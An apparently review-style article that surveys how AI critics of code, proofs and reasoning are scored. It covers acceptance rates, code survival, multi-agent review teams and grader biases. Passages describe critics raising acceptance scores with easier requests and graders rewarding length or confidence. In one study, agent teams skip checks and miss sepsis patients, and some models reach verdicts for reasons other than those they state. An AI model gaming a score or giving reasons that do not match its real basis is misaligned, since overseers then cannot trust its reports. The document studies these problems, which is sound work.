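Much of the spread comes from the definitions. Clicking "resolved" takes less effort than changing the code, and it may mean only that the developer wants the comment out of the way. The rates also depend on which comments are counted, and the CodeRabbit figure covers only the 31,073 out of 332,693 that received a reply. Recorded acceptances therefore make up 3.4% of all its comments and recorded rejections 5.3%. We don't know what the developer thought of more than 90% of the comments, since people can fix a problem without saying so.

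The comparisons between people and AI are firmer because each applies the same rule to both. In both studies, developers acted on human comments at least three times as often as on AI comments. That doesn't necessarily mean the human comments were more often correct. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues classified were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions and passed on knowledge. A colleague waiting for an answer is also harder to ignore than a bot.

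Developers can accept a wrong comment or reject a correct one. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion, and in 25 the developer had postponed a suggestion. Another 112 concerned deliberate design decisions, which the critic often could not have known about. Only 67 involved a plainly incorrect suggestion. In one of these, the critic complained about the grammar of a message that was already in the singular, as the developer wanted. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional problems as invalid, so wrong comments are common, but a rejection doesn't prove that a comment was wrong.

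Developers can also accept bad advice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research on developers who trust AI suggestions too much, or who judge code by whether it looks plausible or passes the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased the codebase's size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because adding a missing safety check also adds lines, but it shows that adoption alone doesn't guarantee better code.

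A critic scored by acceptance can also raise its score by making requests that are easier to accept. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the best predictor of acceptance was a code suggestion that the developer could apply directly. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments with such a suggestion and 64.6% of those without. They also acted on comments about maintainability more often than on comments about functional defects. Copilot, which has the highest acceptance rate, comments widely on documentation, style and design, while 89% of the resolved comments from Codex concern functional defects. Ranking the two by acceptance could therefore favour the reviewer with the easier requests.

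These studies also don't show what developers would have done without the comment. Some may already have noticed the problem. A team could find out by withholding the critic's comments on a random half of its pull requests and comparing how many bugs appear later in each half.

### Learning from the code that survives

Developers' behaviour may still be useful if a critic learns from a great deal of it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built a critic for the open-source coding agent OpenHands in this way. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the job finished. For a segment whose code they could trace, they measured how much of it remained when the project accepted the change:

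code survival = lines still present in the final change / lines the segment added or modified

Survival is the fraction of the agent's lines that remain, so if it wrote 200 lines and 150 remained, survival is 0.75. This is a finer measure than whether the project merged the pull request, because several segments may contribute to one pull request and a person may rewrite some of the code before the merge. But only 4% of segments have a survival figure, and only 6% have a merge result.

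To learn from the rest, the researchers defined 24 features of a segment. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misreading the request or skipping tests. Others record what the user did next, for instance correcting the agent or asking it to undo its work. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features from the conversation, without seeing what happened to the code. A much smaller model then learned to predict the features and, where a label existed, the outcome.

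Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better, scoring 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes. The best critic, trained on code survival and the 24 features, reached 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. Survival is also only a proxy, because a bug can survive as easily as good code.

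The researchers also tested the critic by its effect. They had it pick the best of eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks with tests. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, its pick passed the tests 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random pick. Over all 500 tasks the gain is a little under 5 points, since the choice makes no difference when all eight attempts succeed or all fail. Accepting the first attempt that the critic scored above 0.5 worked about as well and needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight.

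The 24 features made a larger difference to this choice than to the predictions about real users. Without them, a critic trained on survival had an AUC of 0.65 instead of 0.69, but its choices succeeded in only 63.6% of cases. For a critic trained on merge results, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58 but raised its choices' success rate from 57.1% to 72.1%. A critic's skill at predicting what developers will keep is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps select code that passes tests.

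In these tests the critic helps by selecting among attempts, which doesn't require anyone to understand its reasons. The product can also use the critic to prompt revisions. According to OpenHands' documentation, which calls this feature highly experimental, the product asks the agent to review its work when the predicted chance of success is below 60%, or when the critic puts the probability of any one problem above 75%. By default this can happen up to three times. The request may name a problem, such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)", but doesn't specify which test is missing. The gains from selection don't show whether such brief messages lead to better revisions. Testing that would require the control described above, in which the same agent receives a plain request to check its work.

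### When agents review one another

A critique has to reach someone who can and will act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told that it should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. To keep costs down, teams missed more sepsis cases than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent.

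The researchers tried three kinds of critique as a remedy: dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. In each version, a coder had to keep revising until the reviewer approved. They then repeated all three with instructions to test the behaviour of the whole system and request changes for any safety concern. None of these arrangements reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, either on the sepsis task or on a second task about recommending news articles. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

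Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The analysis left out the review arrangements, so why they failed is less certain. A reviewer who sees one module at a time may correctly approve each one even though the assembled program sends septic patients home.

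Such a reviewer could do well on verdicts and reasons for each module and still make no difference to the patients. The great advantage of effect scoring over the other methods is that it would reveal this. But it would not show that the reviewer was a bad critic, because the same comments might have worked if a safety lead had received them. Zhang and colleagues' critic, which examined a coding agent's finished task as a whole and returned its findings to that agent, did raise accuracy. An effect score measures the critic, the reviser and the arrangement between them together, and only an experiment that changes one of them at a time can show which is responsible for the result.

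## How often correct verdicts rest on wrong reasons

Estimates of the share of correct verdicts that rest on sound reasons range from about a quarter to more than four fifths. Much of that spread reflects how good the critics are, but some of it comes from how researchers decide that a reason is wrong. If nearly every correct verdict rested on sound reasons, critiques like the coupon critique would be rare and scoring the verdict would be enough.

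### The human audit of CriticBench critiques

In the audit that helped to motivate RealCritic, Tang and colleagues took 100 problems from the MATH portion of Lin and colleagues' CriticBench and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write an analysis and a verdict on the attempted solutions. Graduate students in science and engineering then compared each critique with the correct solution and rated it as high or low quality.

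| | Verdict matches the key | Verdict does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-quality critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| **Low-quality critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| **Total** | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Verdict scoring would give full marks to 81.3% of these critiques, including the 26.0% that have a correct verdict but a poor analysis. The analysis was good in 68% (55.3 / 81.3) of critiques with a matching verdict and 78% (14.6 / 18.7) of those with a non-matching one, which makes it look as if the critic reasoned better when its verdict was wrong.

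The two percentages aren't comparable, because the students answered one true-or-false question about each critique, and which question they answered depended on the solution and the verdict.

| Solution | Critic's verdict | The critique is low quality if it ... |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Wrong" | misses the true error |
| Sound | "Correct" | claims an error in one of the steps |
| Flawed | "Correct" | contradicts its verdict by pointing out an error |
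| Sound | "Wrong" | contradicts its verdict by confirming every step |

A critique with the wrong verdict counts as high quality as long as it doesn't contradict itself. Suppose a critic rejected the correct razor price of 25 cents because the solver had left out a sales tax that the problem never mentions. The students would have had to rate this critique as high quality, since its false reason supports its false verdict. The 78% therefore measures consistency, and only the 68% is evidence of sound reasons.

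Even the 68% is a rough estimate. The percentages in the table can't come from exactly 100 critiques, but they fit a total of 123, of which 100 had matching verdicts. If so, the standard error is almost 5 points, and the true share could easily be 60% or 75%. Tang and colleagues don't report how many students rated each critique or how often they agreed. They also don't separate correct rejections from correct acceptances, although only a correct rejection requires the critic to find an error. The audit is good evidence that the problem is common in one 2024 model, but not of how common it is in general.

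### Proofs with fatal and recoverable errors

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger test of newer critics on harder work. This benchmark, called VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. (Another *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that check agents' work.) Kong and colleagues had a model judge each candidate proof several times and dropped those that were trivial to judge, so most of the remaining proofs are plausible.

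Experts then read each proof and marked the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, while a recoverable error is a local slip that a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues chose this method because the first error in a proof is often minor, and an answer key that listed only that error would miss the reason the proof fails.

One proof in the set is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, a fixable error. The later steps show that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest without a proof that a shortest curve exists, and this gap invalidates the argument. A critic that rejected the proof only because of the signs in step 5 would reach the right verdict but miss the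 gap in step 9.

Kong and colleagues score each critique twice, first on its verdict alone and then on its verdict and reasons together. For the second score, gpt-oss-120b acts as a meta-verifier, a model that checks critiques, and compares the critique with the experts' notes. When a proof has a fatal error, the critique earns:

- 1 point if it finds the fatal error and every recoverable error before it, and makes no important false claims
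- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a smaller one or adds a few false claims
- 0.5 if it rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or makes many false claims
- 0 if it accepts the proof.

The critic that objected only to the signs would get 0.5. If a proof is valid, the critic gets 1 point for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.

The paper reports accuracy on valid proofs as TPR and accuracy on invalid proofs as TNR, so TNR is the hit rate and one minus TPR is the false alarm rate. The table shows six of the eleven critics. Its last column divides the stricter score by the hit rate, which gives the average credit per correct rejection.

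| Critic | False alarm rate | Hit rate, verdict only | Score on flawed proofs, verdict and reasons | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |

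Between zero and about half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections could miss the fatal error. Its score falls by a quarter, from 73.3 to 55.1, but this doesn't give the exact share because critiques can earn partial credit. GPT-5.5 could average 0.75 credit per correct rejection by always finding the fatal error but missing some smaller slip, or by writing a perfect critique half of the time and missing the fatal error the other half. At most about 15% of Claude Opus 4.8's correct rejections miss the fatal error.

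Critics with lower hit rates tend to earn more credit for each correct rejection. This may be because lenient critics reject only proofs with glaring errors, which are easy to explain. It may also be because strict critics reject some flawed proofs over trivial issues and are right only by chance. GPT-5.5's mistakes give some support to the second explanation. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. The same habit would produce a correct verdict with a bad reason when a proof is flawed.

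Scoring critics' reasons as well as their verdicts lowers their scores considerably but hardly changes their ranking. On average, the score on flawed proofs falls by 12.3 points, and balanced F1, which combines accuracy on sound and flawed work, falls by 9.0. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 76.0 to 74.1 on verdicts alone and trails it by 64.9 to 65.1 when reasons count, a difference too small to matter. None of the eleven critics moves more than two places. Scoring verdicts alone is therefore enough to choose among these critics, but finding out how often to trust their objections requires scoring their reasons too.

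### Weaker critics and lucky catches

The earlier coin-toss model predicts that lucky verdicts will be most common among weak critics. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, found weak critics giving lucky verdicts in software security. In one example, a program frees a cache entry's memory and then tries to log the entry's name. A critic correctly reported that the program uses memory after freeing it, but it blamed an earlier line, where an outdated comment had misled it into thinking that a helper function frees the entry. An engineer who followed this critique would fix the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

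Hu and colleagues tested critics on 64 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired functions, and these two figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. But it named the right type of vulnerability in only 16% of the vulnerable functions, which is fewer than one in four of those it flagged.

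The researchers then had six models record their reasoning in a fixed format, listing each memory operation and the state of the memory after it. A program checked the records against the code and for contradictions. Errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, and 39% of the records in each group got a change of state wrong. Hu and colleagues infer that models are often right for the wrong reasons. However, the errors may have been mistakes in filling out the form that had little to do with how the models reached their verdicts.

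*When Verification Fails* (2026) uses the term "lucky catch" for a correct rejection with a wrong or unrelated reason. In its baseline test, a model checked answers to 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 200 from AIME, a mathematics contest.

| | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 75 of 129 | 117 of 173 |
| Rejections that named the actual error | 19 of 75 | 30 of 117 |
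| Correct answers rejected | 26 of 69 | 6 of 27 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 60% | 69% |
| Accuracy if lucky catches count as mistakes | 31% | 26% |

About three quarters of the correct rejections rested on wrong reasons. Counting those rejections as mistakes cuts the model's accuracy by nearly half on GPQA and by more than half on AIME.

On AIME, though, correct verdicts with wrong reasons may not have been just luck. If the model had found the error in 30 wrong answers and rejected the other 143 at random, at the same 22% rate at which it rejected correct answers, it would have rejected about 62 wrong answers (30 + 0.22 × 143). It actually rejected 117. Even allowing for the uncertainty in the 22% rate, which is based on a small number of correct answers, something other than the errors it named was probably helping it tell wrong answers from right ones. For instance, it could have solved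 the problem again, got a different result, and then looked for an error to explain the difference.

### Telling that an answer is bad without saying why

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers a model had written to the same question. In the first, a model estimated how likely each answer was to contain something a person could criticise. This tests discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a judge decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

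The discrimination-critique gap is the quality of the answers chosen by the first method minus the quality of those chosen by the second. If the gap is positive, the model is better at picking out the worse answer than at showing a person what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues wanted to close the gap because a model that always pointed out the flaws it noticed would be easier to trust.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable so that every statement in a list holds. The gap was negative for addition problems and for a reading-comprehension test called RACE. As the models grew, the gap stayed about the same for summaries and may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but RACE showed the opposite trend. They concluded that the gap depends on the task, and that it wasn't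 clear whether anyone could close it in general.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a flaw and failed to mention it. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model could recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often have problems and mark a summary down without finding a flaw in it. The critique method can also hide a gap, because the judge throws out invalid critiques and the model can therefore suggest flaws it isn't sure about without penalty.

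*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides newer evidence that models can deal with an error without mentioning it. Researchers inserted mistakes into the models' reasoning, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without saying that they had noticed a mistake. The researchers could also control error detection by changing the models' internal activations. A critic's correct verdict could therefore rest on a better reason than the one it gives. That would explain some of the cases where the verdict is right but the stated reason is wrong, though it wouldn't help a person who has only the written critique.

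### Comparing 19 models with human experts

In the largest comparison of stated reasons, Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on preferences between two answers. They measured rationale consistency, the average share of the experts' reasons that a critic recovers. Models that agreed with the experts' verdicts more often generally recovered more of the experts' reasons, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, yet o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash came close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well behind on reasons.

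Model rankings were similar on a separate set of creative-writing tasks with different annotators (rank correlation of 0.85), so the differences between models don't depend on one group of experts. The domain still affects the rankings, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on creative writing.

The best models' score of about 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of their verdicts had bad reasons. In a single comparison, a critic that finds the one decisive flaw but misses three minor ones scores 0.25, even though its verdict is well founded. The average also includes comparisons where the critic chose the wrong answer.

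A score of 0.4 may not be low by human standards. The list of reasons for each comparison combines the remarks of several evaluators, and one person might recover only a small part of it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked which season of the television series *Continuum* shows people having their minds wiped for not paying taxes. Of the four reasons on the list, the first evaluator gave two and the other two evaluators gave one each. Scored against the combined list, they get 50%, 25% and 25%, or 33% on average. One example can't establish a human baseline, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 reflects poor reasoning.

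### How much strict matching explains

The *Continuum* example supports the rival explanation that scores are low because critics lose marks when they give sound reasons that aren't on the reference list. Wang and colleagues make this more likely by instructing the matching model to apply the criteria strictly and to prefer low scores.

VerifierBench has a milder form of the same problem. An objection to a step before the fatal error counts as false unless the experts marked that step, so a critic would lose credit for noticing a real slip they had overlooked. The experts also mark only the first fatal error, so a critic that misses it and finds a second one gets half marks at best.

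People would also score poorly under strict matching, which accepts only the intended flaw, even when most of their criticisms are valid. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and had others review them. Unaided reviewers found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, but the summary writers judged 73% of the reviewers' critiques valid. When reviewers could also read critiques from a model, they found the flaw 45% of the time, and 71% of their critiques were judged valid.

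Strict matching explains the ceiling of 0.4 better than it explains the differences between models. o3 and o3-mini were scored against the same lists under the same rules, so strictness alone would have lowered both scores. It could still have lowered o3-mini's score more if that model's reasons were equally good but less like the experts'. The advertisement example, where o3-mini never checked the lengths, gives little sign of this.

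The result of Tang and colleagues' audit is also hard to explain this way, because the students judged whether each critique had found the true error and did not match it against a list of expected remarks. They rated about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts as poor.

The rival explanation is weakest when researchers plant the error themselves, because they know what the critic should find. *DATUM* (2026) plants one false statement in each of 283 correct chains of spatial reasoning and checks whether critics locate it. In the planted-error studies described earlier, Ebadian and colleagues found the right reason behind more than four fifths of the choices they audited, far more than the lucky-catch figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in Li and colleagues' test, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right reason less than half the time. Strong critics can therefore usually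 explain a correct verdict when the flaw is clear and known, but weaker critics often can't.

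## Whether reasons can be graded reliably

Scoring a critic's reasons requires a grader, and that grader may be as fallible as the critic. A grader of the coupon critique has to notice that the solver did subtract the $2. If it misses this, it will accept a false reason and score the critic too high.

### The regress of graders

Before we rely on a grader's marks, we need to know how often they are wrong. We can compare them with a second grader's marks, but then we need to know how often those are wrong, which takes a third grader, and so on. Suppose graders simply mark each critique as sound or unsound. Let e₁ be the share of critiques that the first grader marks wrongly, e₂ the same share for the second grader, and d the share on which they disagree. Whenever the first grader is wrong, either the second disagrees with it or the second is wrong too. Therefore

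e₁ ≤ d + e₂

If a model disagrees with an expert on 5% of critiques, and the expert is wrong about 3%, the model is wrong about at most 8%. We can observe how often the model and the expert disagree, but we don't know the expert's error rate until someone checks the expert. If another grader does this, the expert's error rate is at most the rate at which the two disagree plus the new grader's own error rate, which is also unknown. However many graders we add, the last one's error rate remains unknown.

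Researchers have proposed two ways to stop the regress. One is to have experts write down what is wrong with the work, so that the grader can compare each critique with their notes. The other is to give the grader an easier task than the critic had, so that its error rate is low even if it is no more capable than the critic. For example, to check the claim that the solver forgot the coupon, the grader only has to look for one subtraction, while the critic had to work out what was wrong with the whole solution.

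In practice the two go together, because expert notes also make the grader's task easier. Without them, part of the task stays as hard as before. For example, the coupon critique never mentions that the second pack is free, and a grader without the notes can't notice this omission unless it solves the razor problem itself.

### Grading with expert notes

Lan and colleagues tested several models as graders of critiques, with and without human-revised reference critiques. The table shows how well the models' grades correlated with people's, where 100 means the rankings match perfectly.

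| Grader | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Instant | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

Human annotators averaged 79.0, so the reference closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and people. It hardly helped GPT-3.5, which suggests that a grader has to be fairly capable to use a reference. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that grade writing. Removing the reference hurt grading more than removing any other part of the instructions, and on one task the judge then agreed with people on only 56% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

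How reliably models grade critiques also depends on the kind of work being critiqued. Even with references, Lan and colleagues found an average correlation across all the models they tested of only 3 for critiques of translations, summaries, chat and similar tasks, but 23 for critiques of mathematics and code. The models were better at writing critiques for the language tasks, where their feedback earned an average grade of 4.9, compared with 3.2 on mathematics and code. Grading critiques therefore seems to have the greatest advantage over writing them where there is a fact to check.

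Kong and colleagues provide the clearest example of grading critiques being easier than writing them. As a critic, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs in their benchmark. As the meta-verifier, the same model was given the experts' analysis and agreed with expert assessments of critiques 96.7% of the time. They call the meta-verifier's task relatively straightforward.

Much of that agreement may come from critiques that take almost no judgment to grade, such as those that accept a flawed proof and so get zero. If a third of the critiques in the check were correct rejections, and all the disagreements were among them, agreement on those would be about 90%. That is still high, but about one in ten marks would be doubtful among the critiques whose marks depend on their reasons.

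By the inequality above, the meta-verifier's error rate is at most 3.3% plus the experts' error rate. A person who checks its marks against the same notes would not catch a mistake in the notes.

### How well people agree

When people are the final judges, their agreement with one another is the best available sign that they are judging something real. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) found good agreement on critiques of agents. Models flagged faulty steps in the records of customer-service and coding agents. Three experienced data scientists then gave each flag one of three labels: "spot on", right step but poor reasoning, or should not have been flagged. On 15 records that all three labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

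Of the 1,131 labeled flags, people judged 555 fully right, 289 right about the step but not the reason, and 287 unfounded. So about a third of the flags on faulty steps came with a poor explanation, as in the coupon critique.

These graders had no answer key, but their task was easier than the critics'. Each critic saw the record only up to the step it was judging, while the graders could also see what happened next. This hindsight probably helped them, though knowing that a task ended badly may also make a grader too ready to accept a weak objection. The graders looked only at flagged steps, so their labels don't cover the faults that the critics missed.

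People agree much less about matters of taste. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues collected critiques of photographs from an online community and had models critique the same photographs. Two people rated 150 pairs of human and model critiques on a five-point scale for similarity in substance. They gave the same rating to only 31.8% of pairs, with an alpha of 0.43. A grader performs a similar task when it matches a critic's reasons to an expert's, so even comparison with a reference is uncertain for matters of taste.

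### What agreement between graders proves

Wang and colleagues calculated critics' rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a critic also gave, with two grading models, a Qwen model without built-in reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. The two graders' scores were nearly identical, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006 on a scale where the best critics reach about 0.4. Wang and colleagues explain that the grader only has to decide whether two short reasons mean the same thing, which even a weaker model can do.

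This is good evidence that changing the grader would hardly change the ranking of critics, but it doesn't show that either grader is right. When d is close to zero, the inequality implies only that e₁ and e₂ are nearly equal, and both could be 2% or 30%. For example, two graders that passed every critique with a correct verdict would never disagree about those critiques, but both would have been wrong on about a third of the ones that Tang and colleagues' students read.

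Wang and colleagues' graders also used the same lists of human reasons and the same instruction to match strictly, so a fault in either would have moved both scores together. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared model biases among the unsolved problems of using models to judge other models' judgments.

In the photograph study, how well the graders agreed depended on what they were asked. Four models rated the similarity of each pair of critiques, and their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86. They agreed less when choosing which critique would be more useful to the photographer. For the two smallest critics, the share of pairs in which a grader preferred the model's critique to the human one ranged from 9% to 81%, depending on the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 made the same choice in 85.8% of all pairs, but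 GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 52.4%. An evaluator who used only Gemini and Claude would therefore have thought that usefulness was easy to grade.

Similarity to human critiques is easier to agree on, but it can miss what matters. Ghiasvand and colleagues had the models write some critiques from only the photograph's title and the photographer's description. They then used a standard numerical measure to compare the meaning of each critique with that of the human ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 with the photograph and 0.58 without it, and one small model scored slightly higher without it. Repeating the calculation would give the same numbers, but the score barely depends on whether the critic saw the photograph.

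### Longer critiques get higher grades

A grader may also reward features of a critique, such as length, that have little to do with its soundness. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on answers to questions about images. GPT-4.1 compared each critique with a reference critique assigned a score of 8 out of 10, which GPT-4o had written using the known answers and a checklist. Critics that wrote more tended to score higher, and no critic with an average length below 1,000 on the paper's scale scored above 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 8.2 and the 72-billion-parameter version 6.9, although their verdicts were about equally accurate (82.9% and 83.4%). The paper attributes the smaller model's higher score to its longer critiques.

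The correlation doesn't prove bias, because a longer critique may find more flaws or explain them better. Lan and colleagues found no sign of a length effect when GPT-4 had their concise references. The two benchmarks used different graders, critics and kinds of reference, so we can't tell which of these explains why the results differ.

Zeng and colleagues regraded five critics using references from Gemini, once with GPT-4.1 as the grader and once with Claude. The ranking stayed almost the same, except that two critics with close scores swapped places under Claude. This agreement doesn't establish that the grades are reliable, because graders that all favour longer critiques would also agree.

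Changing the length while keeping the same critic is more informative. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked the same models for critiques of 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150. Averaged over six critics, GPT-4o preferred the model's critique to the human one 71% of the time, down from 88.7%, and Claude Opus 5 did so 41.5% of the time, down from 51.3%. Some of the drop may be justified, since a shorter critique has room for fewer suggestions. Gemini, however, chose the two smallest models' critiques slightly more often when they were short.

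A stricter test would lengthen a critique without adding content. An evaluator could repeat each point in different words and grade the critique again. Any rise in the grade would measure the bias toward length.

### When the verdict affects the grade for the reasons

People are prone to a different error, which matters because they usually make the final judgment on whether a grader is reliable. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how people read a model's reasoning about moral questions. It used 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and paired each scenario with two explanations, one leading to the correct verdict and one to the incorrect verdict. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the benchmark's label, which reflects a consensus of annotators. Some explanations were clean, and others had a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction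 or an invented detail.

Each of the 800 participants saw one explanation. They said whether its reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgments. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (+0.82) and more weakly with reporting an error (−0.45).

This is unsurprising on its own, since someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has a good reason not to trust the system with the next one. The answers about errors are more informative, because that question was only about the reasoning.

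| Reasoning | People who reported an error when the verdict was correct | People who reported an error when the verdict was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

An incorrect verdict made people more likely to report an error in every row, including the one with no planted error, but did little to help them tell good reasoning from bad. A contradiction raised the reporting rate by 51 percentage points over clean reasoning when the verdict was correct, and by 55 points when it was incorrect.

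Some of those objections may have been fair, since the argument for a wrong verdict must have a flaw somewhere, even if two annotators found none of the three kinds of error. The participants were also online workers judging moral questions, and experts grading critiques of code may be better at judging the reasons separately from the verdict. But the pattern resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in ratings of medical decisions, and critiques, like these explanations, give reasons that lead to a verdict.

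People who grade the process may therefore partly grade the outcome. Suppose two critics both give sound reasons in 80% of their critiques and contradict themselves in the rest. Critic A's verdicts are correct 90% of the time and critic B's 60%, whether or not the reasons are sound. If graders behaved like Park and colleagues' participants, they would pass about 83% of A's critiques and 76% of B's. The 7-point gap would look like a difference in reasoning but would come entirely from the verdicts.

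Hiding the verdict only partly helps, because a critique that says "the second pack is free" makes its verdict obvious. It is safer to compare critics only where they reached the same verdict on the same work. For example, an evaluator could take the flawed solutions that both critics rejected and grade their reasons for rejecting them. Neither critic then gains an advantage from its verdict, although a grader who knows the verdict is correct may still be too generous to both.

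Wording also affects how people grade reasons. Park and colleagues worded some explanations cautiously and others confidently, with phrases such as "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of the cautious explanations and 40.5% of the confident ones. A critic that always sounds certain could therefore get a higher reason score without giving better reasons.

### What graders miss without notes

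Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, both for people and for six models that Park and colleagues tested. The models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step isn't visible in the text, so a reader has to know what should have been there to notice it.

More specific prompts caught more of the missing steps. A general question about errors caught 31%, and a prompt that described the types of error caught 79%. Both produced false alarms on 20% of clean explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps caught 90%, but it produced false alarms on 50% of clean explanations.

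This implies that a grader of critiques can catch false claims more easily than omissions. Without notes, it may well detect that the coupon critique is wrong about the coupon, but it is less likely to detect that a critique has left out the most serious flaw. The grading prompts in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reflect this difference. The grader scores both precision and recall when its prompt includes human critiques, but only accuracy when it has no reference. Without a reference, a critique that makes a single true but trivial remark could therefore get a high score.

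### When a reason score is trustworthy

A reason score is trustworthy when the flaws are matters of fact, the grader has an expert account of them, and people have checked its grades on the critiques that are hard to grade, which are mainly those that correctly reject flawed work. If people check 200 of these critiques and agree with the grader on 90%, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough for most comparisons. The grades should also stay the same when someone pads a critique or makes it sound more confident.

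Some grading errors make critics' scores wrong without changing their ranking. For example, a grader might score every critic half a point too low. But biases towards length, confidence or correct verdicts can change the ranking, because critics differ in all three.

Without expert notes, a score for the accuracy of a critic's claims can still be useful, but a score for completeness needs much more caution. When competent people disagree about what is wrong, as they do about photographs, a reason score measures only how closely the critic's views match theirs.

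## What critics learn when trained on each score

A score can rank finished critics well and still fail as a training target, because training changes a critic in whatever way raises its score. Developers usually train critics with reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques of the same work, and a program or another model gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

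Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the razor solution and all conclude "incorrect". If the reward depends only on the verdict, they all get the same reward. None is above or below average, so the critic learns nothing from them, even if seven attribute the error to the coupon and only one mentions the free pack.

### Inventing flaws to fit the right grade

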